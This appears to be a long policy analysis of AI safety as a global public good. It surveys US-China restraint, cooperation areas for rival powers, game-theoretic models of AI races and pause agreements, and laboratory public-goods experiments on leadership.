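Restraint in AI development is the least promising good for two countries to supply. Barrett's classification groups it with the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing, which need no common fund but are hard to enforce. Restraint by the United States and China is enough only until a third party can build the same system. The release of a dangerous open-weight model is even harder to contain, because nobody can recall the copies. The two countries also can't withhold the benefits of their restraint from any single country. They can only resume development, which raises the risk for everyone, including themselves.

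Governments may not even agree that restraint is a good. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book, objected to calling a ban on therapeutic cloning a global public good, because it was unclear how many people had an informed opinion on it. The same objection applies to slowing AI. A government that expects AI to cure diseases, and doubts that it will cause a catastrophe, would regard a pause as a loss. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry, because it hosts many of the world's largest AI companies. This claim is too strong, since Americans would also suffer in a catastrophe, but the presence of those companies explains why US officials think restraint would lose them so much.

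### Safety work that also advances capabilities

Blomquist and colleagues call the overlap between safety and capability research the "safety-capability paradox," and they sort safety work by how easily researchers can separate it from capability work. Separable work includes tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident procedures, auditing tools and shutdown mechanisms. Work that is hard to separate includes alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI, scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems as they become more capable), and improvements in reliability, which make a model both safer and easier to sell.

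The line between the two is blurry. Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists, depending on whether they require sophisticated AI reasoning. Blomquist and colleagues cite interpretability as a case of overlap, but later list interpretability tools among the work researchers could credibly separate. They worry about "safety-washing," in which developers describe capability advances as safety work. Under a bilateral agreement, either side could use that label to get credit for research it wanted to do anyway. As a partial remedy, they suggest that trusted intermediaries could share the main principles of a safety method while withholding sensitive details.

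Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined this problem area by area in April 2025. They asked whether cooperation would:

- advance the most capable AI systems worldwide, including in dangerous ways;
- help a rival more than it helps one's own side;
- expose sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure;
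- give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The paper rates verification and shared protocols as easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but it does not conclude that rivals should avoid the harder areas.

Verification methods are relatively safe to share because they mostly confirm claims that a developer has already made. A method for checking how much computing power a training run used is unlikely to help anyone train a better model. The main dangers are that inspectors in a data center might learn about its hardware and security, and that a partner might build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory,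 but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Joint development also helps because each side is more likely to trust a method it helped build.

Protocols carry little risk of leaking secrets, since they record what all parties already know. They include safety frameworks, common incident definitions and standards for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. The bigger danger is political, because governments and companies often use standard-setting to favor their own industries, although Bucknall and colleagues think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

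Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train dangerous models, and research software can speed up capability work. But a rival would find it harder to hide rapid progress on a shared system. Some evaluation software poses little risk, and Bucknall and colleagues cite Inspect, from the UK AI Safety Institute, and Singapore's Project Moonshot as examples.

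Evaluations can be hard to share safely because getting a model's best performance often requires techniques that improve it. For instance, telling language models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A precise measure of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a target. Tests for false or biased content raise fewer of these problems than tests of offensive hacking, which may require secret information.

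By these criteria, the biological-weapons test is a difficult case. It includes a procedure for getting the model's best performance, and a weapon builder might learn from its tasks which abilities to look for. The two leaders might therefore publish the danger threshold and the general method but keep the tasks secret. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that evaluators can run a test without revealing its data. A regulator in Brazil could then have a model tested without seeing the tasks, and the leaders could charge for the service. Part of the test would become a club good, because the leaders restricted access to it for security rather than revenue.

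These verdicts are researchers' judgments, based on technical reasoning and examples. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much capability leaks from joint projects, and they left assessing the benefits of cooperation in each area to later work. An area that is safe for rivals to share may not be the one where sharing would reduce the danger most.

### A duty of everyone or of the leaders

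Calling AI safety a global public good can make it harder to press the leaders to act, because they could point to the inaction of others. Blomquist and colleagues add that companies might invest less in safety research if they had to give the results away.

The term can also cause trouble with poorer countries. In climate negotiations, developing countries feared that emissions limits would slow their growth, and the resulting treaty adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities." Blomquist and colleagues expect similar concerns about AI if safety rules delay the technology's benefits for countries that did little to create the danger.

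Blomquist and colleagues propose starting with national and regional rules, each the responsibility of a particular authority, and building international ones on top. Nuclear safety developed this way. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, the United States first tightened its own rules and later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety followed a similar path. This approach works best when early accidents are small enough to learn from. It is less suited to a danger that could spread worldwide the first time it appears, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that adding safeguards after deployment would probably be much harder.

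Great powers might act as a privileged group and supply safety in their own interest. For example, a leading state might enforce safety standards that also protect its technological advantage. That could benefit other countries, but powers acting separately might make the race worse and cancel some of the benefit. The United States and China therefore have a reason to coordinate even on measures that each would take anyway.

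### When non-excludability leads to undersupply

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the usual argument that free riding leads to too little investment in safety. This is often true, but it doesn't follow from non-excludability alone.

The exception is Olson's privileged group, in which one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods reports a 1988 US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the United States would have spent $21 billion and gained $1,373 billion, or 65 times as much, if it alone had made the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that the 1987 Montreal Protocol first required. The United States could not have excluded other countries from the ozone layer's protection, but it did not need to exclude them to gain from the cuts. It had already banned the chemicals in aerosol sprays in the late 1970s,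 as had Canada and a few European countries.

Even a willing supplier may provide too little. Suppose the biological-weapons test costs 100 and is worth 120 to one leader, so the leader builds it alone. A better version would cost 60 more and be worth an extra 30 to the leader and an extra 2 to each of forty other countries. The leader won't pay for the improvement, although it would be worth 110 to the world as a whole. Disease eradication avoids this problem because it either happens or doesn't, but safety research can always go further, so a leader may stop too early.

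Two willing suppliers may also cause delay. If both leaders value the test at 120, each would rather wait for the other to build it. Anomaly notes that best-shot goods can go undersupplied for this reason, even when several countries would each gain by paying. An agreement between the leaders would then settle who pays for the test.

A national government can make companies pay for safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others. It recommends public grants and considers compulsory insurance for frontier developers. If the developers jointly owned the insurer, the mandate would in effect make them partners in safety research. No authority can impose such a mandate on both the United States and China.

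Excludable goods can be undersupplied too, when a supplier withholds them for reasons unrelated to payment. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticizes countries that use export controls and technology blockades to put their own security and interests ahead of the common good. Such a control gives the excluded country a reason to cooperate on safety only if cooperating can get the control lifted.

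For weakest-link goods, excluding a country can make everyone less safe. In the example with efforts of 9, 8 and 3, suppose the leaders punish the third country by denying it their safety tools, and its effort falls to 2. Everyone's safety then falls to 2, including the leaders'. If each leader instead spends one extra unit on helping the third country, its effort rises to 5, and so does everyone's safety. Threatening exclusion makes sense if the third country could do more but chooses not to. If it lacks the money or the experts, the leaders have to pay for its safety work to be safe themselves.

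## Formal models of two AI rivals

Two leaders can both hold back only if neither gains by breaking away, and in a technological race, what one gains depends on how the other would respond. The participation game left out that race, but several researchers have modeled it since 2025. Most of their models have an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone) in which both rivals hold back, and most also have one in which both race.

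### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research and institutions raise a safety threshold at a constant speed g, which is slower than full speed. Both firms are safe while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In this model, pacing means developing at speed g to keep capability exactly at the threshold.

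Let D be the more capable firm's distance above the threshold. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet, is:

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

Here λ₀ is a jump in danger at the threshold, and φ(D) is extra danger that can grow with distance. Because the hazard depends on capabilities that already exist, a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

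Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. A firm's payoff is the sum of its future profits, discounted at rate r and weighted by the chance that no disaster has happened by then:

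Vᵢ = ∫ exp(−rt − Λₜ) · exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ) dt

Λₜ is the hazard accumulated by time t, and the integral runs from now into the indefinite future. Development itself costs nothing.

In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set α at 2, β at 1, r at 3 and g at 0.5. Suppose also that the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold and both firms start at the threshold. If both pace forever, each gets 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 0.4. If both race forever, each gets 1/(r − α + β + λ), or 1/(2 + λ).

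| Hazard λ | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

Two cutoffs separate these regions. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example, which is how much faster the firms' profits grow when both speed up from g to full speed. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth the risk, and either firm would break away from a pause. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example, which is the profit growth a leading firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above this cutoff, the leading firm prefers to slow down even if its rival never will, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh apply the same cutoffs to an "effective hazard," the constant hazard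 that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The leading firm gets 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore races, although both firms would do better if both paced. Negotiations could help here by convincing each firm that the other will pace too, but not below the lower cutoff, where a promise to pace isn't credible.

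In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, while the leading firm waits for it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the country in front would have to give up its lead, which would be difficult for a government that worries about relative gains. Pacing also fails if capabilities start too far above the threshold, because the leading firm then loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

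Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.3 becomes high enough for pacing to be an equilibrium. Two leaders who fund safety research together may therefore also find pacing easier. But nobody in the model pays for safety progress, so we can't use it to tell whether they would fund the research. Racing can also remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at nearly full speed, if the hazard rises in proportion to distance, starting from zero.

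### Hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but real AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and a rival learns of the capability only at deployment. A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival can then race too, but it can't erase the lead.

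In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the formula implies that pacing can last only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09 because the firms have less to lose from a race. Pacing can last at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but it can't last at all if the hazard is below the lower one. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high.

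This gives firms a reason to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could do so through an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the nonprofit METR. Their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that restraint needs to be visible too. In that model, a firm that stops can never restart. If its rival quickly learns that it has stopped, the rival gains only a small extra lead by stopping later, so fast monitoring limits how far the frontier advances.

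### Why a pause agreement can expire

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models two countries that agree to pause but could each advance in secret. The follower starts six months behind the leader. It progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

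If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. When the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, it catches up in ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where G is the gap and δ is the monthly rate of diffusion. This time sets the leader's response window, the period in which it can discover a secret advance and restart its own program before the follower overtakes it. Any delay in restarting shortens the window.

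Gan then assigns payoffs to a game between the two countries. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances while the other fails to respond gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Monitoring can change that. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret program, in findings per month. Over a window of w months, they catch it with probability 1 − exp(−mw). The other country then restarts, and the cheater's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0. Two conditions follow:

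- **Deterrence:** Cheating doesn't pay if m is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w. The numbers 2.2 and 1.5 are how much better off a country is than in a race if it cheats successfully and if both pause.
- **Participation:** Monitoring costs each country 27 times m. Since each gains only 1.5 from a joint pause, neither will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so the agreement is possible. Deterrence requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. At that level, 68% of secret programs would succeed, which many governments would find unacceptable. To cut that figure to 10%, the countries would need more than three times as much monitoring as either would pay for.

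The agreement expires because the supply of chips keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power and reaches the leader's frozen frontier sooner. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year and to 5.74 months after two years, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. A shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

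| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

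Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. Gan lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from a joint pause to 2.6 and reduces the necessary window to 5.44 months. Unlike the others, the 31.8-month figure marks when the game stops applying, rather than when deterrence fails. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

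These dates leave far less time than some proposals require. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause for five years. Gan suggests an earlier restart or a detection standard that tightens over time. In the model, freezing the supply of computing power would also stop the window from shrinking, but governments would then have to restrict chips that industry wants for ordinary uses.

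### How much Gan's dates depend on assumptions

These dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time, the 18-month period of rapid progress at full speed and the 75% chance of catastrophe during that period all come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan chose the growth rate of computing power, the monitoring cost and the national payoffs, in which full strategic control is worth four times as much to a country as survival without it. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that a country that restarts in time fully recovers its position.

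The results also depend on assumptions about the leader. The baseline gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation can hold only until month 12.4. The baseline also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the final milestone first.

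The payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the chance is 80% in Gan's simulation of the race. When Gan uses the simulated risks, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat and win than restart its own program. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. Greater danger therefore undermines Gan's agreement, which depends on a threat to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, enough danger makes a leading firm slow down without any threat.

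### When danger fails to deter

In December 2025, Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that the size of a catastrophe might not affect the race at all. In Tan's model, the first side to deploy artificial general intelligence pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both sides suffer a loss D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

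Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares them. If I is 10 and π is 0.8, each side wants to deploy first as soon as the prize exceeds 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 37.5 when D is 100, or 262.5 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and this higher threshold the "suicide region."

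The result depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other deploys at the same level of risk, so waiting can't make anyone safer. If both sides could wait, they would avoid catastrophe altogether, and the size of D would matter again. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, but the model mostly rules them out by assumption because the two sides can't influence each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's restraint.

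Tan also considers sharing the prize. In the example with D at 100, promising 40% of the prize to the side that comes second would remove the incentive to deploy too early. Two governments could write such a promise into a treaty, but it would be hard to believe because a winner with the overwhelming power Tan assumes could refuse to share the prize.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give states a real choice between pausing and racing, and danger matters again. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of superintelligence. They measure the cost of that loss relative to the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that:

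- both states race if the cost is below about 1.6;
- both racing and pausing are equilibria if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9;
- both states pause if it is higher.

These are much the same three regions as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although the two models have little else in common. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it.

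### Joining an agreement and paying for safety

The models above say little about how two unequal rivals would come to an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware guarantees, consider this question. Such guarantees are devices built into AI chips that let a country prove that it is following agreed rules, or that block violations. Aarne and Petrie set the value of a stable agreement at 1. Neither side gains by cheating as long as:

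(value of winning) × (chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (cheater's chance of winning) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement is stable when a cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. Quick detection lowers that chance by shortening the cheater's head start.

Aarne and Petrie apply the same test to joining and argue that even a country with an 80% chance of winning might sign. With the values just given, it wouldn't sign, because racing would be worth 1.08. It would sign if the risk of catastrophe were 20%, or if the weaker country offered concessions worth more than 0.08. In their formula, losing the race is also no better than a catastrophe, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 61%.

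*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) adds a way to pay for safety research, which the other models take as given. A mediator arranges deals in which two AI labs share computing power and data. It charges them a fee and spends the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Labs join voluntarily because a deal is worth more to them than the fee.

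Kapelko proves that this research would eventually eliminate Tan's suicide region, provided that it doesn't advance capabilities too much. Beyond a critical level of overlap between safety and capabilities research, arranging more deals doesn't help. Under a stricter way of calculating safety progress, unlimited expansion backfires if there is any overlap at all. The deals themselves also speed up the race by giving labs more resources. The scheme therefore needs a reliable way to measure how much a safety project helps capabilities, and Kapelko acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much interpretability does.

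### If a third developer keeps racing

None of these models includes a third developer that races while two leaders pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most capable firm determines the hazard for everyone. If a third firm of equal capability raced, the other two would face the same hazard whether or not they paced. In the earlier example, pacing would reduce their profit growth by 0.5 without making them safer.

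If the third firm were behind, the pair's pacing would keep everyone safe until that firm reached the threshold. A firm that starts one unit of capability below the threshold and races would get there after 1/(1 − g), or two, units of time. But a known end date could weaken the agreement earlier, especially if the two firms can hide their progress. Just before the end, cheating would no longer put future cooperation at risk, so each firm in the pair would expect the other to cheat then and would have a reason to cheat slightly earlier.

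If the two leaders are American developers, the third racer would be a domestic rival just behind them, whereas if they are the United States and China, it would be the next country, which is further behind.

Gan's numbers give a rough idea of how long a third country might take to catch up if the United States and China both paused. If it were racing from six months behind, where Gan places the follower, it would draw level after 12 months, before the pair's agreement expired at month 18.9. A country that relied entirely on its own research would need only six months. The pair would therefore gain more time against a country that mostly copies them, because that country would slow down when they stopped.

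Gan simulates a leader that pauses while a follower keeps racing, which is the closest available substitute for a model with a third racer. In the simulations, a 12-month pause that the leader spends on safety research cuts the risk of global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. This result assumes that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final milestone, perhaps because that country can then stop the other's program. If the follower's program continues to completion, the pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%.

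Some forms of restraint can increase the danger. Gan simulates a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the risk of the leader's own program from 75% to 65%, but it raises the global risk from 80% to 97% because the follower catches up when both have highly capable systems. If two leading countries adopted such a ceiling together, a third country could catch up in the same way.

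A third racer would also weaken the agreement that Aarne and Petrie describe. If an outsider had a 20% chance of winning while the pair complied, and the pair valued that outcome at zero, compliance would be worth 0.8 instead of 1. The agreement would then be stable only if a cheater's chance of winning were below 59%, assuming that the outsider couldn't win if the pair raced.

Work on larger groups doesn't yet fill this gap. Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to reduce the room for a moratorium, citing a 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but they leave the calculation to later research. Tan argues that the loss from a catastrophe would still cancel out with more players, but does not develop that version formally. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports simulated races among three to five AI language models. Behavior varied with the model and its assigned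 persona, and did not change steadily with group size. These findings are exploratory, and none of the races had two restrained leaders facing a third racer.

Publishing safety research may protect the leaders better than a pause alone. In Gan's simulation where the follower's program continues to completion, a 12-month pause leaves a 94% risk of catastrophe. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47%. Keeping capability research secret would also help, because halving the diffusion rate gives the leader almost three more months before the follower catches up. The two leaders would therefore want to share their safety methods widely while keeping secret the methods that make models more capable.

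## Laboratory experiments on leaders and followers

The race models leave out what followers learn from seeing someone else act first. Experimenters can study this in the laboratory by paying students according to their choices in a simple game, letting one student move first in some groups but not in others, and comparing the results. Economic theory supports two opposite predictions about what a first mover will do.

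### Two predictions about moving first

In 1994 the economist Hal Varian showed that a first mover can give less and leave the cost to others. Suppose countries A and B can fund safety laboratories that cost 10 each, and both benefit from every laboratory. The first three are worth 14, 12 and 11 to A, and 13, 11 and 8 to B, and a fourth isn't worth its cost to either. If the countries decide at the same time, A funds three and B funds none, which leaves A with a net gain of 7. But if A moves first and funds none, B funds two, because each is worth more to B than it costs. A then gains 26 without paying anything, and only two laboratories are built instead of three. This works only if A can't add funding later, because after B has paid for two, A would still gain by funding a third.

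Benjamin Hermalin, another economist, argued in 1998 that a leader who knows more about a good's value can persuade others by giving first. Suppose two players can each keep 40 pence or contribute it. Each contribution pays each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability, and only the leader knows which. The follower expects 30 pence back and so keeps the 40. But if the leader contributes first, the follower can infer that the return isn't 0, since the leader would then have kept the 40 pence. The return must be 30 or 60, which averages 45, so the follower contributes too. A leader who expects this will contribute even when the return is only 30, because both players then end up with 60 pence instead of 40.

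Jack and Recalde, who studied community leaders in Bolivia, name free riding and signaling as two ways a first mover can affect what others give. The two effects can occur together, since a first contribution may convince others that a good is valuable while leaving them less reason to pay for more of it.

### Leaders who know more

*Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) tested Hermalin's idea with the pence game just described. 192 students at the University of Nottingham played 18 rounds with changing partners and earned £11.52 on average. In half the sessions only the leader knew the return, and in the other half both players did. In each half, some followers saw the leader's choice before making their own and others didn't.

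The order of moves mattered most when the return was 30 pence, because contributing then costs the individual 10 pence but benefits the pair.

| Who knew the return | Leaders contributing, choice hidden | Leaders contributing, choice visible | Followers contributing, choice hidden | Followers contributing, choice visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 15% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Both players | 16% | 27% | 27% | 9% |

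When only the leader knew the return, making the leader's choice visible raised total contributions by about half. Followers copied a contribution 81% of the time and a refusal 92% of the time. When both players knew the return, visibility didn't significantly change the total. In that case, followers copied a 30-pence contribution only a third of the time, just often enough for the leader to break even. Since most leaders didn't contribute, their example discouraged followers more than it encouraged them.

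This supports leadership by a country that knows something others don't, such as how dangerous its most advanced models are. In the experiment, however, the leader had nothing to gain by misleading the follower. A country that privately thinks the danger from AI is small could still benefit if its rivals slowed down, so those rivals have reason to doubt its signal. Two rivals who held back together might be more convincing than one, since each would be giving up an advantage over the other, but Potters and colleagues didn't test this because each pair had only one leader.

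The game Potters and colleagues used also couldn't have produced Varian's effect, because a contribution was worth the same whether or not the other player contributed. They note that when one person's contribution reduces the value of another's, contributing in sequence will often lower the total. They also cite an earlier experiment with such a game, in which sequential moves did not raise contributions. Safety research resembles that game, since few countries would pay to duplicate a published test. Leading by example is more promising for getting others to adopt a test than for getting them to help pay for it.

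### Leading by example and the power to exclude

Most other experiments use the standard public goods game. In a common version, each of four players gets 25 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so it returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 40. If one player keeps everything while the other three give all they have, the free rider gets 55 and the others get 30. Players who care only about their own earnings should give nothing, but many people, whom economists call conditional cooperators, give more when others do.

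In the leadership version, one player contributes first and the others see how much. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, combined the original data from 14 such experiments, all with a single, randomly chosen leader. Players gave an average of 38% of their tokens without a leader and 51% with one. The 38% figure comes from the 11 experiments that included leaderless groups, where having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points. Contributions fell over time in both kinds of group, but more slowly with a leader.

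Leaders gave 60% of their tokens and followers 48%. Eisenkopf and Kölpin found that when a leader gave ten more tokens, each follower gave about seven more. At that rate, a leader in the four-player game who gives ten more tokens gets back 12.4, for a profit of 2.4, while each follower gains 5.4. Economists call this the "leader's curse": the leader gains, but less than each follower does. A government that worries about relative gains might therefore refuse to lead, at least if some of its followers are rivals.

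In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) ran the four-player game with 25 tokens for 16 rounds. Contributions were higher with a leader than without one, and especially high when the leader could exclude members.

The numbers above suggest why the threat of exclusion works. A player who free rides on three full contributors earns 15 tokens more than by contributing. If an excluded player keeps 25 tokens but gets nothing from the pot, being excluded from the next round means earning 25 tokens instead of 40, which cancels the gain. Two AI powers could threaten to exclude others from their markets or defensive models, but not from the benefits of their restraint. For restraint, the more relevant result is the smaller effect of leaders who could only set an example.

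A leader's power to reward or punish members may matter even more than the leader's example. Gürerk and colleagues (2018) found that this power raised contributions more than leading by example did. When leaders had it, also giving first did not raise contributions further.

Güth and colleagues found that only a minority of groups managed to appoint a leader when given the choice, although groups with leaders did much better. They found no significant difference between permanent and rotating leaders, whereas Eisenkopf and Kölpin found higher contributions in groups whose leader stayed the same.

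### Two leaders

Almost none of these experiments has two leaders, the case that matters for the United States and China. The exception is in *The first follower effect in a public good game* (Cartwright, Lovett and Stepanova, 2017). Lovett's doctoral thesis, *Follow the First Follower* (2017), describes the two-leader game as new to the literature. In the experiment, 130 people played 20 rounds in groups of five. Each player had 5 tokens per round, and every token in the pot again paid 0.4 to each player.

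| Order of moves | Number of groups | Average group total, out of 25 | Average leader contribution, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader, then one follower, then the other three | 8 | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Two leaders at once, then the other three | 9 | 11.1 | 2.9 |
| One leader, then the other four | 5 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| One player at a time | 4 | 8.1 | 2.4 |

Groups with two leaders gave 29% more than groups with one, but there were so few groups that the difference could easily be due to chance. Groups did best with one leader and a "first follower," who moved before the rest and gave about 83% as much as the leader. Their advantage over groups with two simultaneous leaders wasn't statistically significant either. If the advantage is real, one power might do better to act first and let the other respond publicly than to wait until both are ready.

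Cartwright and colleagues also explain why sharing the lead can weaken the incentive to set an example. Suppose each follower has a 50% chance of matching the average contribution of those who moved earlier. A lone leader who gives one more token can expect the four followers to add two tokens between them. The pot grows by three tokens, and the leader gets back 1.2. With two leaders, an extra token from one raises their average by only half a token, and only three followers can respond. The pot grows by 1.75 tokens, and the leader gets back 0.7, less than the token given. In the experiment, co-leaders who gave all 5 tokens earned 11% less than those who gave nothing, while lone leaders who gave all 5 earned 7.6% more.

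An agreement between the leaders would solve this problem. If both give one more token, their average rises by a full token and the followers add 1.5. The pot grows by 3.5 and each leader gets back 1.4, which is better than leading alone. The leaders in the experiment chose separately and couldn't make their contributions depend on each other's, whereas the United States and China negotiated their 2014 climate announcement before making it. The experiment therefore resembles two powers acting at the same time without an agreement. Nobody seems to have tested leaders who act under one.

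Lovett also ran games in which players chose when to contribute, so a group could have any number of leaders. More people volunteered to lead than in earlier studies, but the volunteers didn't give significantly more than the leaders the experimenters had assigned.

### Promising to do more if others do

A leader can contribute unconditionally and hope that others follow, or promise to contribute more if others do. The promise protects the leader from being exploited, but it shows less commitment, because a leader who expects others to refuse can promise a large contribution without expecting to make it.

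Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, tested such promises in a public goods game with one leader and three followers. They wanted to know whether countries should include conditional offers in their pledges under the Paris climate agreement. A promise could raise contributions if it was credible and if keeping it substantially affected the followers' welfare. Each feature had a significant effect only when the leader didn't gain disproportionately from the group's efforts.

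In the four-player game, the size of the leader's promise matters. Suppose the leader promises to give all 25 tokens if the three followers give an average of at least 15, and nothing otherwise. If two followers give 15 each, the third can trigger the leader's contribution by doing the same. That follower gets back 6 tokens from its own contribution and 10 from the leader's, or 16 in return for 15. If the leader had promised only 10 tokens, the follower would get back 10 and would do better to keep its tokens.

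The finding about disproportionate gains is a warning for the AI powers. If they offered to fund safety tests in return for other countries agreeing not to build frontier models, those countries might see the offer as a way to protect the leaders' dominance, even if it was credible and generous.

The condition a leader attaches to its promise may matter too. Hovi's *Leading by Example Versus Leading by Conditional Commitment* describes an experiment that compares unconditional contributions with two kinds of binding promise, one that depends on the followers' average contribution and one that depends on the smallest. Groups of four have 16 rounds to reach a joint target, and they risk losing their savings if they fall short. A condition based on the smallest contribution suits a weakest-link good such as restraint, but it allows a single holdout to release the leader from its promise.

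Two leaders could also make conditional promises to each other, perhaps through an intermediary that carries them out, so that neither has to risk going first. Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022) found in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* that conditional commitments made through a mediator raised contributions.

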